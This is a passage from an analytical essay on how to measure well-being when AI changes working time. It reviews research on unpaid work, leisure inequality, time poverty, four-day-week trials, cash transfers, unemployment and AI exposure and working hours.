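| Spending | $1,000 | $600 |
| Hours of paid work | 60 | 40 |
| Hours of child care and similar work | 10 | 50 |
| Hours of cooking and cleaning | 50 | 30 |
| Inferred productivity in care, per hour | $5.96 | $29.37 |

Judged only by spending and paid work, household 2 would need another $399 to be as well off as household 1. If each unpaid hour is valued at $20, both households consume $2,200 worth of goods and services and work 120 hours, so they are equally well off. In the full model, household 2 is so much better at child care that it could lose $776 and still be as well off as household 1.

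The draft's model, applied to American data for 1995 to 2016, showed differences in welfare about 15% larger than those in a model without unpaid work. A person who didn't know which household they would be born into would give up as much as 13% of lifetime consumption to remove the differences between households, compared with 6% in the simpler model. The best tax system was also more progressive in the draft's model, with an average rate of 21% instead of 13% on an income of $200,000.

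Both research teams accept that hours of unpaid work are much the same in rich and poor households, but they disagree about whether equal hours produce equal results. Boerma and Karabarbounis acknowledge that inequality would hardly change if households differed only in their tastes for housework, so their conclusion depends on productivity differences that they cannot observe and have to infer. Their results hold among households with the same number of children, and in Japanese and Dutch data that record time and spending together. But a parent who can't find a nursery place also spends long hours on child care, and in the model those hours would count as evidence of skill.

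### Leisure and spending together

Extended income leaves out leisure. *Inequality in the Joint Distribution of Consumption and Time Use* (Han, Meyer and Sullivan, 2020) compares the leisure and consumption of the same families by predicting leisure for every adult in the US spending survey. It counts sleep, meals and personal care as leisure. Between 1972 and 2016, average family consumption rose by 75%, while leisure per adult rose by less than 2%.

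Families differ much less in leisure than in spending. In 2016 the 90th percentile of consumption was 3.4 times the 10th, while for leisure the ratio was 1.3, or 1.9 if leisure excludes sleep, meals and personal care. Families that spend less have slightly more leisure, but those at the 10th percentile of consumption had only about 1% more than those at the median. Han and colleagues concluded that well-being is somewhat more equal than consumption, by an amount that depends on how one values leisure.

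For comparisons between countries, Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality in one number. They asked what fraction λ of American consumption would make a person indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in another country. With logarithmic utility, a simple version of the answer is

ln λ = [(e − e₀)/e₀] × u + ln(c/c₀) + v(l) − v(l₀) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

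The subscript 0 marks the United States. Life expectancy is e, average consumption is c, leisure is l, the value of leisure is v(l), and the value of a year of life in the other country is u. The standard deviation of log consumption, σ, measures inequality. Inequality lowers welfare because an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's.

Suppose a country has the same life expectancy as the United States, three-quarters of its consumption, 66 hours of weekly leisure instead of 60, and a σ of 0.6 instead of 0.8. With the leisure preferences from the earlier example, lower consumption contributes −0.288, extra leisure +0.143 and lower inequality +0.140. The sum is −0.005, so λ is 99.5% and the two countries have nearly equal welfare. The published results show milder versions of this pattern. France's GDP per person was about 67% of the American level, but its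 welfare was about 92%. Many developing countries, where lives are shorter, were further behind the United States in welfare than in GDP per person.

Averages of leisure can still mislead, because v(l) gives time off the same value whether people chose it or lost their jobs. In their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016), Jones and Klenow also warn that the index captures transitions poorly, because it uses a single year's data and assumes that leisure and mortality at each age stay fixed. A country in the first years of rapid AI adoption would be in such a transition.

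### Too little time to live on a poverty-line income

Averages and totals can hide families that have enough money only because they are short of time. The American poverty line was originally based on the cost of a thrifty diet, which takes time to shop for and cook. In *The Time-Poor* (1977), the economist Clair Vickery argued that a poverty standard needs to measure both money and time. Every household needs a minimum of money and a minimum of hours at home, and above those minimums it can substitute one for the other. A lone parent with a full-time job has to buy meals and child care that other families provide for themselves, and so can be poor on an income well above the official line.

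Researchers at the Levy Economics Institute of Bard College turned Vickery's idea into a procedure, the Levy Institute Measure of Time and Income Poverty. Ajit Zacharias, Rania Antonopoulos and Thomas Masterson applied it to three Latin American countries in 2012. For each adult, they calculate a weekly time balance:

X = 168 − M − aR − L

M is the minimum time for sleep, meals, washing, a little rest and the few family tasks nobody else could do. R is the household work a family of that size needs to live on a poverty-line income, and a is the adult's share of it. L is paid work plus commuting. If X is negative, the person has a time deficit. The researchers add up the household's deficits, price them at the cost of hiring a replacement, and raise the family's poverty line by that amount.

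Consider a mother of two who lives without another adult and earns $34,000 a year. The poverty line for three people is $27,000, so official statistics count the family as not poor. She needs 92 hours a week for M and 45 for household work, and she spends 40 hours at her job and five commuting:

168 − 92 − 45 − 45 = −14

At $15 an hour, 14 hours of help every week costs $10,920 a year. Her adjusted poverty line is therefore $37,920, and the family is poor by the Levy measure.

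Now suppose AI lets her do the same job for the same pay in 34 hours. Her deficit falls to eight hours and her adjusted poverty line to $33,240, so the Levy measure no longer counts the family as poor. Income statistics would miss this gain because the family's income hasn't changed. The result also depends heavily on the thresholds. If the family needed only 38 hours of household work, her original deficit would have been seven hours and her adjusted line $32,460, so the family would not have counted as poor even before AI.

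The Levy measure counts each partner's time deficit separately, without assuming that the other will use spare hours to cover it. For example, a couple might each spend 45 hours a week on work and commuting and have 55 hours of household work to do between them. If the wife does 70% of the household work, she has a deficit of 7.5 hours and her husband has 14.5 hours to spare. The measure raises their poverty line by $5,850 to account for her deficit. If they shared the household work equally, each would have 3.5 hours to spare and their poverty line would not rise.

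Including time deficits raised the share of households counted as poor from about 6% to 11% in Buenos Aires, from 11% to 18% in Santiago and from 41% to 50% in Mexico.

Goodin and colleagues' discretionary time, described earlier, also starts from necessary hours, but it treats long hours at work as a choice. They set necessary personal care at 80% of the median, necessary housework at half the median for similar households, and necessary paid work at the hours it takes to earn half the median income. They call the gap between a person's discretionary time and actual free time the "time-pressure illusion", and found it was largest among two-earner couples without children. The Levy measure uses the hours people actually work, so a consultant who works 60 hours a week could have a time deficit, but her income would far exceed the adjusted poverty line.

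Discretionary time better distinguishes people who are busy by choice from people who have to be, while the Levy measure is better at finding families whose pay doesn't cover the cost of replacing the housework and care their jobs leave them no time to do. But the Levy measure would count a worker who wants 40 hours of work and can get only 20 as having no time problem.

### How people feel during their time

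Even two people with equal free time may not get the same out of it. In *National Time Accounting* (2009), the economist Alan Krueger, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues proposed measuring this directly. People reconstruct the previous day episode by episode and rate how strongly they felt happy, tense, sad and so on. An episode is unpleasant if the strongest feeling was a negative one. The U-index is then

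U = hours spent in unpleasant episodes / all hours rated

Someone who was awake for 16 hours and spent three of them in unpleasant episodes has a U-index of 19%. Krueger and his colleagues chose this definition because people use rating scales differently. If one person rates every feeling two points lower than another would, the strongest feeling is still the same. The drawback is that a mildly irritating meeting and a miserable one count equally.

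Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues compared women in Columbus, Ohio, with women in Rennes, France. The Americans were more likely to call themselves very satisfied with their lives, but the French women spent a smaller share of the day in unpleasant states. In *Are We Having More Fun Yet?* (2007), Krueger applied ratings of activities to American time diaries since the 1960s. Men had gradually moved away from unpleasant activities. Women had not, although Aguiar and Hurst found in time diaries that women also gained leisure. Women had replaced much of their housework with paid work, and leisure hours alone don't show whether that was an improvement.

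The U-index could also fall if AI took over the most tedious part of a job while hours and pay stayed the same. Neither income statistics nor a record of hours would show this change.

*Not all leisure is created equal* (Gautham, Hetschko and Howley, 2024) found that people in poorer families had more leisure time but rated themselves less happy during it. During other activities, mainly paid work, happiness fell slightly as income rose. The paper used the American Time Use Survey for 2010, 2012 and 2013, when interviewers asked people how they felt during three randomly chosen activities. The sample contained 34,565 people and 21,728 episodes of leisure, mostly socialising, television, reading and sport.

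The researchers estimate that a family with ten times the income of another would be only about 9% of a standard deviation happier during leisure. Being with friends rather than alone was associated with a difference more than four times as large. Happiness during leisure rose with income only up to about the middle of the income distribution.

Gautham and colleagues tested whether richer people enjoy leisure more because they have less of it, or because they spend it differently. The poor watched almost eight more hours of television a week. Differences in the amount of leisure explained about 10% of the link between income and enjoyment of leisure, and differences in activities and company about 18%. Stress during the day explained 23%, and people's rating of their life as a whole 50%. The researchers take the last two as signs that money worries spoil free time. The stress result supports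 them, but the life rating is a loose proxy for money worries, since a low rating could reflect illness or loneliness just as easily.

They then multiplied each person's weekly leisure hours by their average happiness during that time. Someone with 28 hours at an average score of 4.2 out of 6 gets 117.6. By this measure the poor's advantage in leisure was half as large as in hours alone, and when the researchers subtracted negative feelings from happiness, it was no longer statistically significant. That the adjustment shrinks the advantage is more believable than the amount by which it does so, because the multiplication treats a score of four as worth twice a score of two, which nothing in the survey justifies. Had the scale run from one to seven, hours would have counted for more and the poor would have kept more of their advantage.

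### The price of an hour

Researchers who want a total in dollars have to put a price on time. They can value unpaid work at replacement cost, the wage of someone hired to do it. Gautham and Folbre follow the Bureau of Economic Analysis in using a housekeeper's wage for all unpaid work, since valuing cooking at a chef's wage would assume that everyone cooks like a chef. Valued this way, unpaid work would have added 39% to GDP in 1965 and 26% in 2010. Leisure has no replacement cost, because nobody can hire someone to rest for them, so researchers have to value it at each person's own wage or at a common price.

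Suppose a well-paid worker earns $60 an hour, spends $1,800 a week and has 30 hours of leisure. A low-paid worker earns $15 an hour, spends $600 and has 36 hours.

| Price of an hour of leisure | Well-paid worker | Low-paid worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure not counted | $1,800 | $600 | 3.0 |
| Own wage | $3,600 | $1,140 | 3.2 |
| $15 for everyone | $2,250 | $1,140 | 2.0 |
| $30 for everyone | $2,700 | $1,680 | 1.6 |

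The low-paid worker has a fifth more leisure, but counting leisure at each worker's own wage makes the two look more unequal. Counting it at a common price makes them look more equal, and more so at a higher price. Most of this equalizing effect is arithmetic, because adding the same amount to a large number and a small one always shrinks the ratio between them. Even if both workers had 30 hours of leisure, the ratio at $30 an hour would fall to 1.8. A finding that leisure reduces inequality therefore means little without the price and hours used to calculate it.

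The choice of wage can also reverse a trend. The value of unpaid work per American household fell by 25% between 1965 and 2018 when priced at a housekeeper's wage, and by 20% at state minimum wages. At each person's own wage it rose by about 46%, because wages grew faster than hours fell. People without jobs have no wage of their own, so researchers have to estimate one from their age, sex and education. Any price based on wages would also fall if AI drove wages down, which would make free time look less valuable just when people had more of it.

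Gautham and Folbre found that inequality grew more in extended income than in cash income at every wage they used to value unpaid work. In logarithms, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 0.33 for cash income. For extended income, it grew by 0.51 at a housekeeper's wage, 0.48 at double that wage and about 0.40 at people's own wages. At a housekeeper's wage, the gap grew because poor households lost hours of unpaid work that had made up much of their living standard. At own wages, it grew because the hours of well-paid people, who increasingly marry each other, rose in value.

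## What shorter weeks, cash payments and job loss show about freed time

Studies have found that people's lives change in very different ways depending on whether they gain free time through a shorter week, a gift of money or the loss of a job. According to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. He is right about the arithmetic, since both cut total hours by two-fifths, and a common price for leisure would value the free time equally.

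### Four-day weeks at full pay

In most trials of a four-day week, employees work 80% of their previous hours for full pay and try to produce as much as before. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes this from part-time work, where pay falls with hours, and from compressed schedules, which fit the same hours into fewer days. Of the three, only the full-pay version gives workers a productivity gain in the form of free time.

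The largest study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* by Fan, Schor and colleagues, surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries before the move to a four-day week and again after six months. The organisations first spent about eight weeks cutting meetings and other wasted time, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 out of ten, as The Jerusalem Post reported. Mental and physical health also improved. Employees at 12 companies that kept their old hours did not show this pattern. More than 90% of the organisations kept the four-day week, and well-being was still high a year after the start.

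All those companies volunteered, probably because their managers already thought the work would fit into four days, and the 12 comparison companies were not randomly assigned. Employees rated themselves, and those who wanted to keep their Fridays off had a reason to give favourable ratings. According to Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, most were white women or men with degrees who worked in professional services and non-profit organisations, and women outnumbered men. The study therefore provides little evidence about nurses or warehouse workers. The best evidence that time itself mattered is that people whose own hours fell more improved more. If the gains had come only from novelty or gratitude to the employer, the size of the cut should have made little difference.

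Iceland's trials covered a wider range of jobs, including those in schools, hospitals and social services. Between 2015 and 2020, about 2,500 workers, 1% of the country's workforce, went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* lists less stress, better general health and more time with family among the results. However, the evaluation compared these workers with only 354 others and apparently did not adjust for differences between the groups.

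Some trials also measured how much workers valued the extra day off. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) reports that after a trial with more than 900 workers at 33 businesses, 42% of employees said they would need a pay rise of 26% to 50% to return to five days, and 13% said no amount would be enough. A fifth day is 25% more work, so both groups valued the day off at more than their ordinary rate of pay. By comparison, the worker at the starting point of the earlier numerical example, once given 32 hours for the same $800, would need only 21% more to go back to 40. The employees' answers were hypothetical, though, and people often ask for more than they would accept.

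### Laws that shortened the week

Laws also apply to firms that would never shorten their weeks voluntarily. Japan lowered its standard week from 48 hours to 40 in steps between 1988 and 1997. Korea went from 44 to 40, starting with workplaces of more than 1,000 people in 2004 and reaching those with 20 to 49 by 2008. Both countries still allowed longer weeks, but employers had to start paying overtime rates after fewer hours, at 25% extra in Japan and 50% in Korea.

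Both governments had collected time diaries before and after. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh (2011), in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time*, found that the average time people aged 15 or over spent on work, commuting, job search and study fell by 37 minutes a day in each country. Adjusted for age and education, the fall was about 18 minutes a day, or two hours a week. Koreans worked 104 minutes less on Saturdays and only 16 minutes less on weekdays, so most of the gain came when friends and family were also at home. On average, people in both countries spent all of the freed time on leisure, sleep and personal care, and none on housework. Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh (2013), in *A gift of time*, found that the Koreans most likely to be affected put some of their freed time into housework.

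Whether those people were better off is harder to establish. Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee (2014), in *Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?*, used surveys from before the laws to estimate how likely people were to work the targeted hours, given their sex, age and education. They then compared changes in life satisfaction between people who were more and less likely to work those hours. Average satisfaction fell in both Japan and Korea, but it fell less among the people most likely to be affected. The differences were small. A rise of two standard deviations in the likelihood went with a relative gain in satisfaction of 0.16 standard deviations for Japanese women, 0.07 for Japanese men, 0.05 for Korean men and 0.02 for Korean women. Only the results for Japanese women and Korean men were statistically significant.

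These estimates are fragile. When the researchers allowed the effects of age and education to change over time, the Japanese estimates became implausibly large and the Korean one for men turned negative. In a survey that followed the same Koreans, those who had worked overtime in 1999 were 0.13 standard deviations more satisfied in 2009 than similar people who had not, but the difference was not significant in 2007 or 2010. The working paper's abstract states that satisfaction "may have increased", but the published version, *Does labor legislation benefit workers?* (Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee, 2017), omits the "may". The evidence fits a modest benefit better than a loss, but it would not convince a sceptic.

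In the simplest theory, a limit on hours can only hurt workers, because they already work as much as they want. Hamermesh and his co-authors point to a "rat race" as the main exception. If young lawyers stay late only to look more committed than their colleagues, a rule that sends them all home puts none of them at a disadvantage. A law can also hurt workers if employers respond by lowering hourly pay or hiring fewer people.

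Evidence from France, which cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35, suggests that some people valued the freed time and others did not. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá, 2008) compared workers at large firms, which the law covered first, with those at small ones. Total employment did not clearly rise. More people took second jobs, and some moved to small firms that still offered longer hours, which suggests that they did not value the shorter week. But *Worktime Regulations and Spousal Labor Supply* (Dominique Goux, Eric Maurin and Barbara Petrongolo, 2014) found that when a wife covered by the law worked about two hours less a week, her husband worked roughly half an hour less, presumably to be at home when she was.

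### Money without work

Cash payments are a cleaner test of how much free time people choose, because nobody tells recipients to work less. The largest recent American experiment gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020, and 2,000 others $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas and Illinois. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised income by around 40% (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Recipients kept the money whether they worked or not.

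People who received the cash payments worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Income excluding the payments fell by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents for each dollar received. The baseline worker in the earlier model would have cut 6.6 hours a week. One reason for the gap is that the payments lasted only three years, so it made little sense to leave a good job for them.

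Another reason is that few jobs allow a worker to drop an hour or two. At the start, 44% of those with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours. Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be employed. Assuming a job takes 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, that accounts for 78 hours a year per person, or 1.5 hours a week. Most recipients' hours therefore barely changed, and nearly all of the reduction came from a few people who had no job when they otherwise would have, which is the same pattern of hours that a small round of layoffs would produce.

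Participants recorded how they spent their time in a phone app diary for one random weekday and one weekend day each month. Most of the freed time went to leisure and to travel other than commuting. Child care, exercise, job search and self-improvement hardly changed. Spells without work lasted 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8, but recipients did not end up in better jobs, and the results rule out a gain in wages of more than 60 cents an hour.

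The recipients' well-being rose in the first year but had returned to the comparison group's level by the second, even though they had more money and more free time, which they had chosen. The first year overlapped with the pandemic, when $1,000 a month may have relieved more worry than usual. But the fading also limits what satisfaction scores can show, because a group's satisfaction may stay flat even if its members would strongly object to giving the time back.

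Other American pilots seem to contradict the finding on jobs. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, reports an average employment gain of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. But only four of the 30 pilots paid 500 people or more. With 100 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference in employment by about seven percentage points, nearly twice the effect Vivalt and colleagues found.

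Swedish lottery prizes show how people respond to money that doesn't run out after three years. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, David Cesarini and three colleagues (2017) compared people who held similar tickets but won different amounts, so luck decided who became richer. Winners' yearly earnings fell at once by about 1.1% of the prize, or 11,000 kronor on a prize of a million, and stayed lower for years. The drop was similar across ages and levels of education, and winners cut their earnings by more than their spouses did. Vivalt and colleagues note that about 40% of the response over five years came from people who stopped working altogether, so a larger share of the Swedes than of the Americans shortened their hours and kept their jobs. The lottery study used tax and employment records, so it cannot show how winners spent the freed time. Later work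 on Swedish winners found lasting gains in well-being.

### Free time after losing a job

Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis (2013), in *Time Use During the Great Recession*, compared time diaries from American states where paid work fell by different amounts between 2003 and 2010. Out of every ten hours of lost work, people spent about five on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and three on housework. Job search took 2% to 6% of the lost time, and much of the rest went to child care, education and health. The average Japanese or Korean adult did no more housework after laws shortened the working week, but people who lose pay as well as hours have a reason to cook and repair things themselves.

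The unemployed are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but their days may not feel worse. For *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Andreas Knabe and three colleagues asked about a thousand employed and unemployed Germans to rate their feelings through the previous day. The unemployed felt sadder than the employed when doing the same things. But they could do those things while the employed were at work, which most people enjoy less than leisure. Over the whole day, the two groups felt about equally good on average. A statistician who tracked only the U-index could therefore miss most of the harm from a wave of layoffs.

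That study compared different people, and those who lost their jobs may have been sadder to begin with. Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller (2011), in *Job Search, Emotional Well-Being, and Job Finding in a Period of Mass Unemployment*, surveyed the same group of about 6,000 people on unemployment benefit in New Jersey every week. These people grew unhappier the longer they were out of work, and they felt especially bad while looking for a job. The two studies are compatible, because people spend so little of the day looking for work that feeling bad while doing it barely lowers their average mood.

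The classic field study of unemployment is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving about three-quarters of its nearly 500 families without anyone in work. In the winter of 1931–32, the researchers asked people there to fill in hourly time sheets. Many men could name little between getting up, the midday meal and going to bed. Loans from the workers' library had fallen by about half since 1929, even though it had stopped charging. When the researchers timed people on the main street, the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. The women had lost their factory jobs too, but cooking and mending clothes on very little money kept their days full. A measure that counted only free hours would have ranked the men among the most fortunate people in Austria.

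### Questions that separate chosen from unchosen free time

A time diary alone can't reliably show whether people chose their free time, but it can offer clues. People whose employer shortens the week tend to gain time on the same days as everyone else, while the unemployed also gain weekday mornings, when their friends are at work. More housework suggests lost pay. However, some Koreans used a shorter week for housework, and some Americans who received monthly cash payments had weekdays free because they chose to leave their jobs. Asking people directly works better, though every question has its own weakness.

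| Question | Sign of chosen time | Sign of unchosen time | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At your current hourly pay, would you work more, fewer or the same hours? | Same or fewer | More | Someone on very low pay may want more hours at any level |
| Why do you work part-time, or not at all? | Family, study, retirement | No full-time work available | People who have given up looking may call themselves retired |
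| When your hours last fell, who decided, and what happened to your pay? | The worker, or pay held steady | The employer, and pay fell | People may not know why hours changed |
| How much more pay would you need to return to your old hours? | More than in proportion | Little or nothing | The offer is hypothetical |
| How satisfied are you with your life, and how did you feel yesterday? | Both steady or higher | Life rating falls, daily feelings may not | Satisfaction drifts back over time |

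The third question would be the most useful for AI because it records the event itself. A translator whose agency halves her work and a programmer whose firm gives her Fridays off could both answer the first question with "the same hours". The translator could give that answer because she has found other uses for her time. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what happened to their pay and who made the decision.

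Researchers can already use the second question. The Current Population Survey asks part-time workers why they work part time and people outside the workforce whether they want a job. Researchers can link these answers to the same people's time diaries, although the answers, like the earnings figures, are a few months old by the time of the diary.

### The 2026 argument over a shorter week

In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, the American economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that people who fear AI will take all the jobs overlook the possibility of shorter working hours. He points out that Americans work about 1,800 hours a year, the French about 1,500 and Germans about 1,330. If AI made workers much more productive, the United States could keep 150 million people employed by shortening the week and lengthening holidays. In his example, productivity rises by one-third and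 the working year falls to 1,200 hours.

His arithmetic is wrong. If output per hour rises by a third, producing the same total takes 1,350 hours a year, and cutting that to 1,200 would require a 50% rise. The corrected figure is still close to Germany's current working year, so his main point holds. But the calculation assumes that people take the whole gain as time rather than goods, and that hourly pay also rises by a third. If hourly pay stayed the same, a worker on 1,350 hours would lose a quarter of their yearly income.

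In testimony to the US Senate, Schor (2025) calculated that the United States has used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to reduce working hours, while Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands have used between 25% and 38%. Juliet Schor co-wrote the four-day-week study and has long advocated shorter hours. At the American rate, Baker's one-third gain would shorten the working year by about 40 hours, or one week. At the European rates, it would shorten the year by three to five weeks.

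Schawbel, who has studied shorter weeks for seven years, agrees that they work well but thinks employers won't grant them. He argues that the personal computer and the internet extended work into evenings and weekends, and that the average American week has shrunk only from 38 hours to 34 since 1950. He also cites the head of the office-space company IWG, who expects firms facing rising costs to fill any freed time with new tasks. Starting in 1950 favours his argument, because most of the fall in working hours came earlier. And some employers will grant a shorter week voluntarily, as the 141 organisations in the trials did.

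Competition makes his prediction plausible for most of the others. Suppose AI lets two rival firms produce their old output in four days. One gives its staff Fridays off. The other keeps the five-day week and sells 25% more for the same wage bill, so the first firm's labour cost per unit is 25% higher than its rival's. The first firm can afford that if rested employees work better or stay in their jobs longer, or if there is no demand for more of the product. Otherwise it will be under pressure to return to five days. A law that covers both firms removes the pressure, at least from domestic rivals, and Schor asks for one on similar grounds. She says the country has been stuck at five days for 85 years and doubts it will move without government help.

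Baker and Schawbel therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Baker says hours can fall, and blames business interests and the politicians they fund for the lack of a decline. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026) argues that strong unions and fair laws would spread the gains, as they did between 1947 and 1973. Productivity grew by about 3% a year in that period, and roughly a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s. But the period is better evidence that gains can be shared as pay than as free time. American wages rose quickly, while hours per adult showed no lasting fall, so even a return to the bargaining power of the 1950s might raise workers' pay and leave them working five days a week.

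## Hours and leisure in jobs exposed to AI

If employers fill the time AI saves with new tasks, as Schawbel expects, people in the occupations AI affects most should be working longer weeks. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found this pattern in twenty years of ATUS diaries. Their result for the whole period is fairly solid as a correlation, but their larger estimate, of almost four extra hours a week after the release of ChatGPT, is probably much too high.

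### An exposure score built from patents

Jiang and colleagues began with the diaries of 131,324 people aged 16 to 65, leaving out full-time students under 25 and the armed forces. They then dropped the technology sector to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it, which left 124,385 people. They kept unemployed people in the sample under their most recent occupation. The average person did 35.2 hours of paid work a week, not counting commuting, and had 55.3 hours of leisure, which includes any time beyond seven hours a day spent on sleep, meals and personal care.

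AI exposure is a score for how closely an occupation's tasks match what AI can do. To construct one that changes over time, the researchers took the AI patents granted in the United States from 2000 to 2023 and kept the most-cited 1% from each year, about 9,000 in all. GPT-4o mini, a language model made by OpenAI, then compared each patent with the official list of tasks for every occupation. For each of 8.6 million pairs it gave a similarity score s from 1 to 10, and a label d, which is 1 if the patent mainly complements the worker, −1 if it mainly replaces the worker and 0 if it does neither. Adding up the patents i from the latest five years gives two measures for each occupation:

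exposure = Σ sᵢ

net complementarity = Σ sᵢdᵢ

For shop assistants, the model scored a patent on product recommendations 7 and labelled it a complement, and scored a patent on checking suspicious payments 6 and labelled it a replacement. If both had appeared within the same five years, they would have added 13 (7 + 6) to the occupation's exposure and 1 (7 − 6) to its net complementarity. The model labelled 77% of all patent-occupation pairs as complements and 19% as replacements. Electrical engineers and management analysts score high on both measures, while barbers and dancers score low on both. Data entry clerks and bank tellers have high exposure but low complementarity.

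### Longer weeks, less leisure

To study ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, the researchers compared diaries from 2022 and 2023. They replaced their patent score with one by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, which rates how much ChatGPT could help with an occupation's tasks, and ranked occupations from 1 (least exposed) to 100. They then estimated how the change in work hours varied with rank, adjusting for age, sex, education, race, marriage and children, and for changes common to a state or an industry. Each step up the ranking went with an extra 0.075 hours of work a week in 2023, relative to 2022. Over the 50 steps from the 25th to the 75th percentile, that adds up to 3.75 hours a week.

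| Comparison of the 75th percentile of exposure with the 25th | Diaries | Paid work, hours a week | Leisure, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 2022 to 2023 | 8,148 | +3.75 | −3.85 |
| 2004–2023, across occupations | 124,059 | +2.25 | −1.55 |
| The same, adjusted for exposure to robots, routine work and offshoring | 124,059 | +1.80 | −1.25 |
| 2004–2023, as an occupation's own rank changes | 124,059 | +1.15 | −0.95 |

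The last row is the most convincing of the long-run estimates because it compares each occupation with itself over time. This removes constant differences between occupations, such as those between engineers and barbers, that have nothing to do with AI.

Nearly all of the leisure lost in the last row was time spent away from screens, while television, games and recreational computing barely changed. The largest single fall, about half an hour a week, was in sleep, meals and personal care, though Jiang and colleagues emphasise the loss of relaxing, socialising and travel. The fall in socialising was too small to distinguish from chance.

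Hours rose more for women than for men as an occupation's exposure increased, by about two hours a week for the same 50-step move. Women in the sample worked 4.6 hours less on average than men in the same occupation, so the gap in paid work narrowed. This is progress towards equality if only paid work is measured, but it might not be if leisure is measured, since women already have less of it.

### Why better tools might lengthen the week

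The researchers explain their findings with a standard model of an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. The employer sees only output, which depends partly on luck, and pays a fixed sum plus a share of output. The employee's effort, which the researchers treat as hours, is

a = γ / [k(1 + krσ²)]

Here γ is output per hour of effort, k is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance in output due to luck. The formula is exact only when γ is 1. When γ is higher, the employer would also offer the worker a larger share of output, so hours would respond more strongly to productivity than the formula implies.

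AI that makes each hour more productive raises γ, and with it the reward for working longer. This is the substitution effect from the earlier labour-supply model. In the diaries, a 50-step rise in an occupation's net complementarity went with 1.3 more hours of work a week and 2.3% higher hourly pay. Together these raise weekly pay by about 6%. Earnings statistics would count all of that as a gain to workers, though more than half of it comes from working longer hours.

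Monitoring lowers σ² by letting an employer measure work more accurately, so luck matters less and it becomes cheaper to tie pay to results. With every other term set to 1, halving the variance raises effort by a third, from 0.50 to 0.67. To test this, Jiang and colleagues scored occupations by how much AI could help employers direct, evaluate and discipline staff. Among 65 occupations that people could do from home, employees in jobs more open to such monitoring worked 2.2 hours a week longer after 2020, again for a 50-step difference.

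Self-employed people have no boss to watch them, so the researchers used them as a check and found no significant effect. This check is weak because it used only 644 diaries, and the margin of error on the 50-step difference was about 20 hours a week either way. For software that directs workers, the estimate was larger for the self-employed than for employees.

Weak bargaining power can remove the income effect, the tendency of workers to take more leisure as they get richer. If the gain from AI goes to owners or customers, workers are no richer, so only the incentive to work longer remains.

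### Who received the gain

The clearest evidence on bargaining power comes from places where employers compete hard for staff. In the quarter of local job markets with the most vacancies per job, a 50-step rise in complementarity went with almost an hour less work. Elsewhere, the same rise went with about two more hours, a difference of 2.9 hours. This is consistent with workers in a strong position taking some of the gain as free time. The test covers only hours, so it can't show whether those workers also got larger pay rises.

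In industries where a few firms dominate sales, complementarity with AI went with almost no rise in hours, perhaps because those firms keep more of the gain and share some with staff. A second measure of competition, based on how similar firms' products are, gave a weaker result that could be due to chance. The researchers infer that customers receive much of the gain in competitive industries, but they don't measure prices.

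Among listed companies, those whose workforce became more exposed to AI earned higher returns on their assets. Each extra hour of predicted weekly work was associated with a return 0.26 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5.4%. The researchers calculated these hours from the exposure scores, so the result is good evidence that exposed firms were more profitable but adds little evidence that longer hours were the reason.

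Workers' own ratings are the evidence least favourable to the idea that they gained. On Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, greater exposure to AI was associated with lower ratings for the job overall and for work-life balance, and with more complaints about surveillance. But the overall rating fell by only 0.026 points on a five-point scale, about 2% of a standard deviation. Under the theory set out earlier, people who freely choose longer hours at higher pay are better off, and a drop this small is weak evidence that these workers were worse off.

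### Doubts about the ChatGPT estimate

The margin of error around the 3.75-hour estimate runs from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. With this much noise, an estimate below about 2.9 hours would not have been statistically significant, so if the true effect were one hour, the researchers could have detected it only by overestimating it almost threefold. The test also compares just two years, so it cannot show whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising. They may well have been, since the long-run data show a steeper link between exposure and hours in 2014–2023 than in the decade before.

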